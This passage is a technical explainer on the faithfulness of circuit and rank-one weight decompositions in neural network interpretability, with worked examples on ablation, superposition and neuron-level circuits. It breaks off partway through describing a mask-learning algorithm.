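# Faithfulness of Sparse-Circuit and Rank-One Explanations of Neural Networks

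## Background: weights, activations and the parts of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output from its input. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the network behaves well, but nobody specifies what each weight is for. To explain the network's computation, researchers split the network into parts and then state which parts produce the output on a given input. A way of splitting the network is called a decomposition, and a small set of parts and connections said to carry out some behaviour is called a circuit.

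Some methods look for sparse circuits, which consist of a few of the network's own units or a few units in a transcoder, a substitute layer trained to imitate an original one. Others split the weights into very simple matrices that add up to the originals. Either kind of explanation is faithful, roughly, if it describes what the network actually computes. But a wrong explanation can predict the output as well as a right one, and understanding how requires some knowledge of the network's layout and a little linear algebra.

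### How a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. One small example is the model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained to analyze in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It has 67 million weights in four layers. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,277 and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

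The network first looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token, the token's embedding. Numbers like these, which depend on the input, are activations. The weights stay the same whatever the input is. Each layer then applies two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. It adds its result to it. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that enter layer $\ell$, then

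$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The final vector equals the embedding plus everything the blocks have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself. A block "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by one matrix and "writes" to it by adding the output of another. After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

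The MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Each neuron uses its row of $W_{\text{in}}$ to take a weighted sum of the stream, applies the nonlinearity $\sigma$ to that number, and adds the result back to the stream along the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The simplest nonlinearity is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The 67-million-weight model uses a smoother function, GELU, on 3,072 neurons per layer. Without $\sigma$, the two matrices would combine into one and the MLP could only compute a linear map, so much of the difficulty in explaining a network comes from the nonlinearity.

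An attention block consists of several parallel heads, six per layer in this model. At each position, a head computes a query $q = W_Q h$, a key $k = W_K h$ and a value $v = W_V h$, each with 128 entries. The dot product of one position's query with an earlier position's key, divided by $\sqrt{128}$ and passed through a softmax, gives the weight that the later position places on the earlier one. The head averages the values using these weights, and the matrix $W_O$ maps the result back into the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines which positions the head reads from, while $W_O W_V$ separately determines what information it moves and where in the stream it writes it. The block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs.

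Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the four attention matrices and two MLP matrices in each of four layers, 24 matrices in total. Larger models use variations on this design. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions gated neurons in Llama 3 and MLPs in DeepSeek-V3 that consist of many separate "experts".

A normalisation step complicates the picture of the stream as a simple sum, because it rescales the vector to a standard size before each block reads it. Elhage and colleagues and Barez and colleagues both fold most of this step into the neighbouring matrices and treat the rest as a single scaling factor, which is reasonable while the input stays fixed. It is less reasonable when parts are removed. The factor depends on the whole vector, so removing one contribution also changes the scale of all the others.

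### Matrices as sums of rank-one parts

Nearly everything a transformer learns sits in matrices, and the simplest matrix that does anything is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector and a row vector:

$$W = u v^\top, \qquad Wx = (v \cdot x)\,u.$$

A rank-one matrix $uv^\top$ takes the dot product of the input $x$ with the read vector $v$ and multiplies the write vector $u$ by the result. Every output is therefore a multiple of $u$, and the part of $x$ perpendicular to $v$ has no effect. For example, if $v = (1,3)$ and $u = (2,1)$, the input $(1,1)$ gives $v \cdot x = 4$ and the output $(8,4)$.

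Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number of them that will do. Here is a matrix of rank two, split in two ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

If this matrix feeds two neurons, the first split gives each neuron its own part, while the second mixes the two neurons. Infinitely many other splits, including sums of three or more rank-one matrices, also add up to the same matrix. Requiring the parts to add up to the weights is therefore a weak condition, and preferring one split over another requires some other criterion.

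The second split above is the singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard choice in linear algebra. It writes a matrix as

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where all the vectors have length one, the read vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, the write vectors $u_i$ are too, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ are positive and run from largest to smallest. There are exactly as many terms as the rank. In the example the singular values are 3, for the read vector that points along $(1,1)$, and 1, for the one along $(1,-1)$.

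*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies singular value decomposition to the attention heads of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It treats each pair of singular vectors as a direction the head reads and a direction it writes, with the singular value as the strength of the link. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats a head as a set of channels, each of which passes information between two tokens only when both line up with that channel's singular vectors. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split a head in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, that was already known for copying names. One of its singular directions separated names from action words, with average activations of about +3.5 and −4.4 respectively. A second responded to names in general, and a third almost only to the first token of the text. Ahmad and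 colleagues concede that singular directions are not guaranteed to match the steps of the computation.

The concession is justified because the SVD depends only on the matrix, while a network's output also depends on what happens after the matrix. Suppose a ReLU follows the two-by-two matrix above, and the data contain only the inputs $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The first input lies along the strong direction, which has singular value 3. The matrix sends it to $(-3,-3)$, and the ReLU turns that into $(0,0)$. The second input is perpendicular to the strong direction. The matrix sends it to $(1,-1)$, and the ReLU turns that into $(1,0)$. Deleting the strong part would change neither output, but the SVD would still rank it first, whatever function came next. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their method as something like an SVD that takes later nonlinearities into account and allows more parts than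 the rank.

### More features than dimensions

The usual explanation for why a matrix would need more parts than its rank is superposition, where a network stores more features than there are dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, typically as a direction in its activation space.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When all five features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was usually absent, it represented more than two, in overlapping directions.

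An example with five feature directions spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane shows why rarity matters. If one feature is active with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, the readings along its two neighbours are 0.31, and the readings along the other two are −0.81. These four unwanted readings are interference. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading before the ReLU sets them to zero and leaves the active feature at 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active with strength 1, each one's own reading falls to 0.19, so the ReLU outputs 0 for both and 0.31 for the inactive feature between them. The scheme therefore works only if such pairs are rarely active together.

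When features overlap, the weights between them must overlap too, as Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) observe in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. In the pentagon example, the network is meant to copy each feature to itself, which calls for a five-by-five matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The actual matrix has 0.31 and −0.81 in place of the zeros. These "interference weights" are real connections in the network, but they serve no purpose and tend to make its predictions slightly worse. The matrix also has rank two, so an SVD returns only two parts for the five copying circuits. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider methods of this type inadequate because they cannot find more directions than there are dimensions.

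The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more promising units to interpret than directions in the residual stream. The residual stream has no special directions, since one could rotate it, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing what the network computes. Even so, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts that Geva and colleagues, in 2020, found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Superposition would produce this, but so would feature directions that don't align with individual neurons, even in a layer with no more features than neurons.

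Attention heads do not correspond one-to-one with functions. The GPT-2 head above seems to perform several functions, and Bushnaq and colleagues found one function spread over several heads. In layer 1 of their model, one head attends mostly to the previous token, but a single pair of rank-one parts, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix, drives attention to recent tokens in both that head and others in the layer.

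Neurons can still be useful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers abandoned neurons in recent circuit work without a proper comparison, and that it would be prudent to explore them fully before turning to alternatives. The paper also acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

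### Removing parts and measuring the damage

To find out whether a part matters, researchers remove it and see what changes. This is ablation. The removal can mean setting the part's contribution to zero or substituting its value from another input, and it need not be total. For a matrix split into rank-one parts, one multiplies each part by a mask $m_i$ between 0 and 1,

$$W' = \sum_i m_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

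and runs the network with $W'$ in place of $W$. A mask of 1 keeps a part whole and a mask of 0 deletes it.

Researchers usually describe the damage with two numbers. One is cross-entropy loss, which measures how well a model predicts real text. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. The 67-million-weight model scores 2.71, which is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about one in fifteen every time. Uniform guessing over its vocabulary would score 10.8.

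Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the altered network with the original and ignores the right answer. If the original assigns probabilities $p(y)$ to the possible next tokens and the altered network assigns $q(y)$, then

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two networks' output distributions are identical. Suppose the original network gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the ablated network gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, the cross-entropy is 0.69 for both networks, but the KL divergence between them is 0.42. KL divergence is generally more informative than cross-entropy for claims about how a network works, as opposed to how well it performs.

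Ahmad and colleagues used it to choose which singular directions to keep. On sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", they kept about 9 percent of the directions and reached a KL divergence of 0.21. The reduced network gave the same answer as the full one 77 percent of the time.

### Different parts, same output

A low KL divergence shows that the kept parts are enough to imitate the network on the tested inputs, but not that the network uses those parts to get its answer. The earlier two-neuron layer is small enough to check by hand. One explanation keeps only the first neuron, and a rival keeps only the weaker singular part.

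| Input | Full layer | First neuron alone | Weaker singular part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (2, −1) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Both explanations are perfect on the first two inputs, and each discards half of the parts in its own split. The neuron explanation does better on the third input and the singular-part explanation does better on the fourth, so more data would not simply show that one of them is the true explanation.

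Trained networks can also have many explanations that all predict their output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1), then enumerated every possible circuit inside it. Eighty-five different circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly when run alone, and each allowed on average about 536 different readings of its neurons as logic gates. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow the choice to one. These are toy networks, and training one on several tasks at once reduced the number of rival explanations, so the count for a language model is unknown. Méloux and colleagues also leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique if it is only used to predict or steer the network. Uniqueness matters a great deal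 for understanding how the network arrives at its output, because when two explanations predict the same output but name different parts, we need some way to tell which of them describes the computation.

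## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Researchers use "faithful" and similar words for at least four properties. The most common is output agreement, which means that the explanation, run alone, gives nearly the same output as the network. Completeness means that the behaviour disappears when researchers delete the explanation's parts from the network and keep everything else. Parameter faithfulness means that the parts add up to the network's weights. Mechanistic faithfulness means that the explanation computes the output in the same way as the network, which is what most readers would take "faithful" to mean. It is also the hardest property to test, and an explanation can have the other three while describing the wrong computation.

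### Reproducing a behaviour and removing it

A simple way to score a circuit is to follow the probability of a single output token. Let $P(\text{full})$ be the probability that the intact network gives to that token, $P(\text{circuit})$ the probability with only the circuit switched on, and $P(\text{circuit removed})$ the probability with only the circuit switched off. Then

$$F = \frac{P(\text{circuit})}{P(\text{full})}, \qquad C = \frac{P(\text{circuit removed})}{P(\text{full})}.$$

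$F$ measures output agreement, and $C$ measures completeness, with a lower $C$ meaning a more complete circuit. A perfect circuit has $F = 1$ and $C = 0$.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) computed both ratios for a small language model they had trained on children's stories. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.983. With only 11 MLP neurons left on and the rest set to zero, the probability is 0.940, so $F = 0.940/0.983 = 0.956$. Setting only those 11 to zero lowers the probability to 0.195, so $C = 0.195/0.983 = 0.198$. Zeroing 11 random neurons barely changes the prediction ($C \approx 0.998$).

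The two ratios can come apart, as two more of their circuits show:

| Predicted word | Neurons in circuit | P(full) | F | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 0.983 | 0.956 | 0.198 |
| table | 19 | 0.988 | 0.961 | 0.008 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.905 |

The circuits for "table" and "mirror" have the same $F$, but removing the "table" circuit destroys the prediction, while removing the "mirror" circuit leaves about 90 percent of the probability in place. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways. The three "mirror" neurons are enough to produce the word, but the network can also produce it without them, so an explanation that lists only those three leaves out whatever else was producing it.

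$F$ is also a fairly crude measure of output agreement. It can exceed 1 if the neurons outside the circuit lower the predicted token's probability in the full model. A 20-neuron circuit for "chase" gives the word a probability of about 0.91, compared with 0.815 in the full model, so $F = 1.11$, which reflects a deviation from the model even though the score is higher. $F$ also measures agreement on only one token. In the earlier example where ablation swaps the probabilities of the second and third tokens, $F$ for the first token is exactly 1, although the KL divergence is 0.42.

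A large effect from removing neurons does not show that they store or retrieve the answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the lead stayed the same. The activations were nearly constant across questions. The model depends on that constant signal, but there is no evidence that the signal contains anything specific to Paris or Stockholm.

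### Different computations with the same result

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms can sort a list, and you can't tell from the finished list which one ran. To sort 3, 2, 1, selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it with the first, which gives 1, 2, 3 in one step. Insertion sort moves the 2 in front of the 3, which gives 2, 3, 1, and then moves the 1 to the front. Someone who assumed the wrong algorithm would predict every finished list correctly but would be wrong about the list halfway through. For networks, Olah is particularly concerned that a substitute mechanism may behave differently from the original on inputs unlike the training data.

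Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, a decomposition that satisfies simple tests and explains nothing. Write $f(x \mid \theta)$ for the network's output on input $x$ with weights $\theta$. For every input $x$ in the training data, invent a separate part $\theta_x$, choosing its numbers so that

$$f(x \mid \theta_x) = f(x \mid \theta).$$

Declare that $\theta_x$ is important on $x$ and on no other input. These parts won't add up to the network's weights, so add one more part, the remainder:

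$$\theta_{\text{rest}} = \theta - \sum_x \theta_x.$$

A network's weights can be split into one part for each training input, which perfectly reproduces the network's output on that input, and a remainder that makes the parts sum exactly to the weights. If we declare that the remainder is never important, this decomposition is a giant lookup table. Building it requires knowing the network's outputs but not how the network produces them, and it has no entry for a new input.

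A network with two weights illustrates this. Suppose the weights are $(1,1)$, so the network adds its two input numbers, and the training data contain only $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$. The output is 3 in both cases. Let part A, for $(1,2)$, have weights $(3,0)$, and let part B, for $(2,1)$, have weights $(0,3)$. The remainder is then $(1,1) - (3,0) - (0,3) = (-2,-2)$.

The network does not triple either number, although according to this explanation it triples the first when it receives $(1,2)$ and the second when it receives $(2,1)$. Part A alone still outputs 3 on $(1,2)$, the same as the network, so output agreement is perfect. The three parts sum to $(1,1)$, so the decomposition is parameter-faithful. Removing part A leaves weights of $(-2,1)$, which output 0 on $(1,2)$, so completeness is also perfect. Part B does equally well on $(2,1)$. The error shows up only on new inputs, such as $(1,1)$,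 where the network outputs 2 and both A and B output 3.

Unlike in this linear example, completeness would not hold automatically in a deep network with nonlinearities. But a vast number of weight settings match the network on any one input, so there is a lot of freedom to choose one that satisfies completeness.

### A stricter condition

Bushnaq and colleagues respond with a stricter requirement. Let $S(x)$ be the set of parts that the explanation marks as important on input $x$. Then every set of parts that contains $S(x)$ must reproduce the network's output on $x$:

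$$f\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in T} \theta_i\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta) \quad \text{for every set } T \text{ with } S(x) \subseteq T.$$

The full version also covers partial removal. Important parts keep a mask of 1, while the masks of unimportant parts, including the remainder, can take any values between 0 and 1. No choice of these values may change the output much. Output agreement only concerns the case where $T$ equals $S(x)$, which removes all the unimportant parts at once. An explanation can pass this weaker test because, for example, two of the removed parts cancel each other.

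In the two-weight example, the explanation marks only part A as important on $(1,2)$. Four sets contain it:

| Parts kept | Combined weights | Output on (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 |
| A and B | (3, 3) | 9 |
| A and remainder | (1, −2) | −3 |
| A, B and remainder | (1, 1) | 3 |

The lookup table gives the right answer when all the unimportant parts are absent or all are present, but not when only some are present. Part B should make no difference on this input, yet adding it to A triples the output. By contrast, the decomposition into $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with one part for each input number, meets the condition. On $(1,2)$, both parts are important, so the only set to check is the whole network. On $(1,0)$, the first part is enough, and adding the second changes nothing.

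The same condition lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. Suppose that the parts in $S_1$ explain the output on $x_1$ and the parts in $S_2$ explain the output on $x_2$. Their union contains both sets, so it must work on both inputs:

$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1} \theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_i\Big), \qquad f\Big(x_2 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_2} \theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_2 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_i\Big).$$

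The lookup table fails here as well, because combining its explanations of $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ gives weights of $(3,3)$, which output 9 on both inputs. With a decomposition that meets the condition, one could combine explanations of single inputs into an account of a narrow behaviour, such as closing brackets, and then continue to broader behaviours. The errors need not accumulate, because the condition already covers every larger set. However, the union of parts keeps growing and eventually includes most of the network. A broad explanation can stay short only if the same parts recur across the explanations it combines.

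Checking the condition fully is impossible. Bushnaq and colleagues decompose their language model into nearly 10,000 live parts, about 205 of which count as important at a typical token position. The remaining parts can be removed in more than $2^{9{,}700}$ combinations at each position, even without counting partial removals, so they test random removals and search for the most damaging ones.

The condition is also trivial to satisfy on its own. If the whole network is treated as a single part that is important on every input, there are no other parts to remove, so the output never changes. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also ask that as few parts as possible be important on any input and that each part be simple.

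### Matching interventions and matching steps

Bushnaq has also described mechanistic faithfulness in terms of interventions. Any intervention on the explanation, such as switching off one of its parts, must have a counterpart in the weights of the original network. If an explanation contains three mechanisms, there must be a setting of the weights that runs all three, a setting for each pair, and a setting for each mechanism alone. These settings need not be sums of fixed parts, so this requirement is weaker than parameter faithfulness in that respect.

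This formulation excludes different explanations than the strict condition does. The lookup table passes, at least on a literal reading, because its parts are themselves weights and the original network could run any combination of them. Transcoders meet the condition less easily. Suppose a two-by-two matrix acts on a plane in which three features overlap, and a substitute layer has a separate latent for each feature. Any latent can be switched off without affecting the other two. But a matrix's effect on two non-parallel directions determines its effect on the whole plane, so no change to the original weights could switch off the third feature and leave the first two as they were.

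Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare intermediate steps instead of parts. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that outputs agree, from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation $E$ is explanatorily faithful to a model $M$ on a given data distribution to the extent that the intermediate activations $E$ gives at each layer closely match those of $M$. They base this definition on the "ur-explanation", an idealized account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it learned. They argue that interpretability research should aim to recover this account, not invent a plausible story that fits the outputs.

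Comparing steps would distinguish the two sorting algorithms, whose lists differ after the first move. Olah similarly argues that requiring each transcoder to reproduce its own layer's output limits how far the explanation can diverge from the network between one layer's output and the next. But a transcoder can still misrepresent how its layer computes that output. Olah built a transcoder for a layer that computes absolute values, and it devoted a latent to one frequently repeated input that the layer doesn't treat specially.

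In fact, a lookup table can match every step exactly. Suppose that on some input a matrix $W$ receives the activation vector $a$. The rank-one matrix

$$\frac{(Wa)\,a^\top}{a \cdot a}$$

turns $a$ into $Wa$, just as $W$ does. Making one such matrix for every layer and every training input gives a table whose intermediate activations are all correct on the data it covers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do say elsewhere in the paper that the causal structure of the explanation must match that of the model at each stage, and that stronger wording is needed to exclude the table. Matching activations on a fixed set of inputs is not enough, however many layers one checks.

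At the other extreme, a full record of the network's arithmetic on one input is faithful by any of these standards, but it is far too long to be illuminating. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof of the network's output on that input.

### Whether there is one true explanation

Referring to "the" computation assumes that there is a fact about which mechanisms a network uses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends this assumption with a version of the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. The paper argues that because networks predict new data remarkably well, their internal structure must correspond to real structure in the world, so there is an ur-explanation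 to be found. It then applies the same argument to the researcher's explanation. If that explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations respond to interventions as genuine representations should, it would be a strange coincidence for the explanation to be far from the ur-explanation.

The paper concludes that the ur-explanation is unique, but its argument seems to support existence much better than uniqueness. An explanation's success is good evidence for it only if rival explanations do worse, and Méloux and colleagues found rivals that did equally well. Besides counting circuits in their exclusive-or network, they took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for neurons that could be carrying out each one's steps. They tested these neurons by overwriting them with values from another input and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted.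 Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 minimal ways in total to locate them in the network. Widening the network from two to five neurons per layer raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that people who believe in one true algorithm need evidence that singles it out, so identifiability is a precondition for their claim. Choosing the simplest explanation won't always settle which one is right. In one of the paper's examples, a symmetry of the model exchanges two minimal explanations, so any preference that respects the symmetry has to rate them equally. The strict ablation condition has the same limitation. If two neurons are identical and a later step only checks whether at least one of them is on, an explanation can mark either neuron as important and leave the other out, and both versions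 pass the condition.

There is some evidence of this in language models. Yavuz asked three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, whose answer is just the country, usually made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed it in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third.

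The neurons' effects were mostly additive, so different small subsets of the 12 could each be enough to produce the answer. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models have several mechanisms for the same answer. Some of the non-uniqueness comes from asking for the smallest sufficient set, since a list of what all 12 neurons contribute would be the same whichever subset one picked. The exclusive-or result is harder to explain this way, because there the algorithms themselves differ.

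The case for one split over another can also depend on which inputs the network receives, even when the weights stay the same. In the two-weight network, the parts $(3,-1)$ and $(-2,2)$ sum to $(1,1)$, just as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ do. If the only inputs are $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, both splits need both parts for each input, so the strict condition doesn't favor either one. If the inputs also include $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the split into $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ needs only one part for each of these, while the other split still needs two.

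Bushnaq and colleagues call parts that meet all their conditions strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, provided one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. If a method found the same parts when run from different random seeds, that would be some evidence for them, although a method could be consistently wrong. Méloux and colleagues point out that some theories in physics, such as Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, posit different entities but make identical predictions.

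### Faithfulness by degrees

Several of these authors doubt that faithfulness is a yes-or-no matter. Olah says it is probably a spectrum, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as faithful "to the extent that" activations match. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the binary definition in causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a high-level algorithm describes a lower-level system, does not allow for partial or imperfect explanations.

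Superposition gives a reason to tolerate some error. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each shift an output score by 0.01, in random directions. Together they typically shift it by about 0.3, since most of the effects cancel. But removing every circuit that lowers the score leaves about 500 that raise it, for a total of about 5. Taken literally, the strict condition would require an explanation to list all 1,000 circuits as important, on an input where the network hardly uses them. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the inactive circuits are slightly involved, and describe an explanation that omits them as "*mostly* mechanistically faithful". Olah likewise expects a good transcoder not to copy a layer's sensitivity to its inputs perfectly, because part of that sensitivity is an artefact of superposition.

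An explanation's degree of faithfulness depends on how it is measured. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and extend it to include the choice of how to measure precision. The lookup table shows why that choice matters, because its average error on the training inputs is zero but its error after a single wrong removal can be enormous. A claim that an explanation is 95 percent faithful therefore means little unless we know which inputs and removals were tested and how the damage was measured.

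Bushnaq and colleagues suggest letting practical needs determine how faithful a decomposition must be. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology, for example, would remove parts that matter in biology texts and need the model to behave as before on everything else. It may not matter that a finely tuned combination of removals would break the model on one unrelated input, as long as nobody is likely to make that combination by accident. They don't consider this answer fully satisfying, and it depends on knowing roughly which removals one will want to make. A decomposition intended for unplanned uses would need to meet a stricter standard.

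## Sparse circuits in the network's own units

The most direct way to explain a network is through the units it already has, such as neurons, attention heads and single weights. These units certainly exist, so the hard part is choosing which ones to include in the explanation and interpreting them. Researchers usually pick a narrow task and a metric for the network's performance on it. They score each unit by its effect on that metric, remove the lowest-scoring units, and check how much of the behaviour the remaining units can produce.

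### Scoring neurons in an ordinary language model

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* applies this procedure to subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta. Each example pairs two sentence openings that differ in the number of one noun, such as "The parents" and "The parent". Harder examples place another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The measure is the logit difference, the score the model gives the correct verb form minus the score it gives the other form. For each of four sentence templates, the researchers used 300 pairs to choose neurons and 40 others to evaluate the choice.

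Deleting every neuron in turn would take one run of the model per neuron, so they estimate the effects from gradients. If $m$ is the logit difference and a neuron's activation is $a$ on one sentence and $a'$ on its partner, the simplest estimate of the neuron's contribution is

$$(a - a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

This is exact only if $m$ responds linearly to the neuron. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over several points between $a'$ and $a$, which takes a separate backward pass for each point. In the paper, RelP produces better circuits and needs only one pass. It computes the derivative in a copy of the model whose nonlinear operations are frozen at the values they had on this input.

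Llama's neurons, for example, use the function $z \cdot s(z)$, where $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z = 2$ the output is 1.76. The ordinary derivative is 1.09, which would give the input a credit of 2 × 1.09 = 2.18, more than the whole output. RelP treats $s(2) = 0.88$ as a constant, so the credit is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. It also treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step and the attention weights as constants. Where the network multiplies two activations, RelP halves the credit. If the activations are 2 and 3, each gets 3 of the product 6, whereas ordinary derivatives would give 6 to each. The total credit therefore stays the same from layer to layer.

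Because the attention weights are frozen, the scores leave out a neuron's effect on where later heads attend. But the researchers use the frozen copy only to rank neurons. To evaluate a circuit, they run the real model with every neuron outside the circuit set to its average activation, so leaving out an essential neuron would lower the output agreement. Agreement is the share of the logit difference that the circuit restores. If the difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron averaged out and 4.6 with only the circuit active, agreement is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9.

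Earlier comparisons made neurons look like a poor choice partly because they used the MLP's output, after $W_{\text{out}}$ has mixed the neurons together. Circuits over the activations that enter $W_{\text{out}}$ were about 100 times smaller, probably because the MLP's output lies in the residual stream, which has no special directions. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect output agreement and completeness. That is about as compact as the circuits the paper built from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. The attention heads keep running in full, however, so the 200 neurons account only for the MLPs' share of the task.

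The connections between neurons are a bigger problem. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections, too many for anyone to read in a diagram, to get just over 80 percent agreement.

They had more success with groups of neurons. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method selected 257 neurons. They took the 23 whose automatically generated descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into six groups, with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant to test whether the answer changed as the label implied. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On 50 questions of this kind, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from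 the capital to the state in most cases. This is good evidence that the groups do roughly what their labels describe. However, the explanation covers only 23 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers chose those 23 because they were easy to interpret.

### Learning which parts to keep

Scoring units one at a time can miss how they work together. If two neurons can do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so both may look unimportant even though the network needs one of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, choose all the units at once by learning a mask.

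Their units, which they call nodes, are very small. A node is one neuron, one entry of a head's query, key or value vector, or one coordinate ("channel") of the residual stream at a point where a block reads from it or writes to it. An edge is a single nonzero weight that connects two nodes. For each task, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every node $i$ a number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1, starting slightly above zero.
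2. Set the mask $m_i$ to 1 if $\tau_i$ is positive and to 0 otherwise. Replace the node's activation $x_i$ with $m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\bar{x}_i$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the training text. Use the same mask for every prompt and every token position.
3. Run the model on a batch of task prompts and compute $L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$, where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the cross-entropy on the task.
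4. Adjust the $\tau_i$ to reduce $L$. The mask jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful slope, so use the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve in its place. Clip each $\tau_i$ back to the range from −1 to 1.
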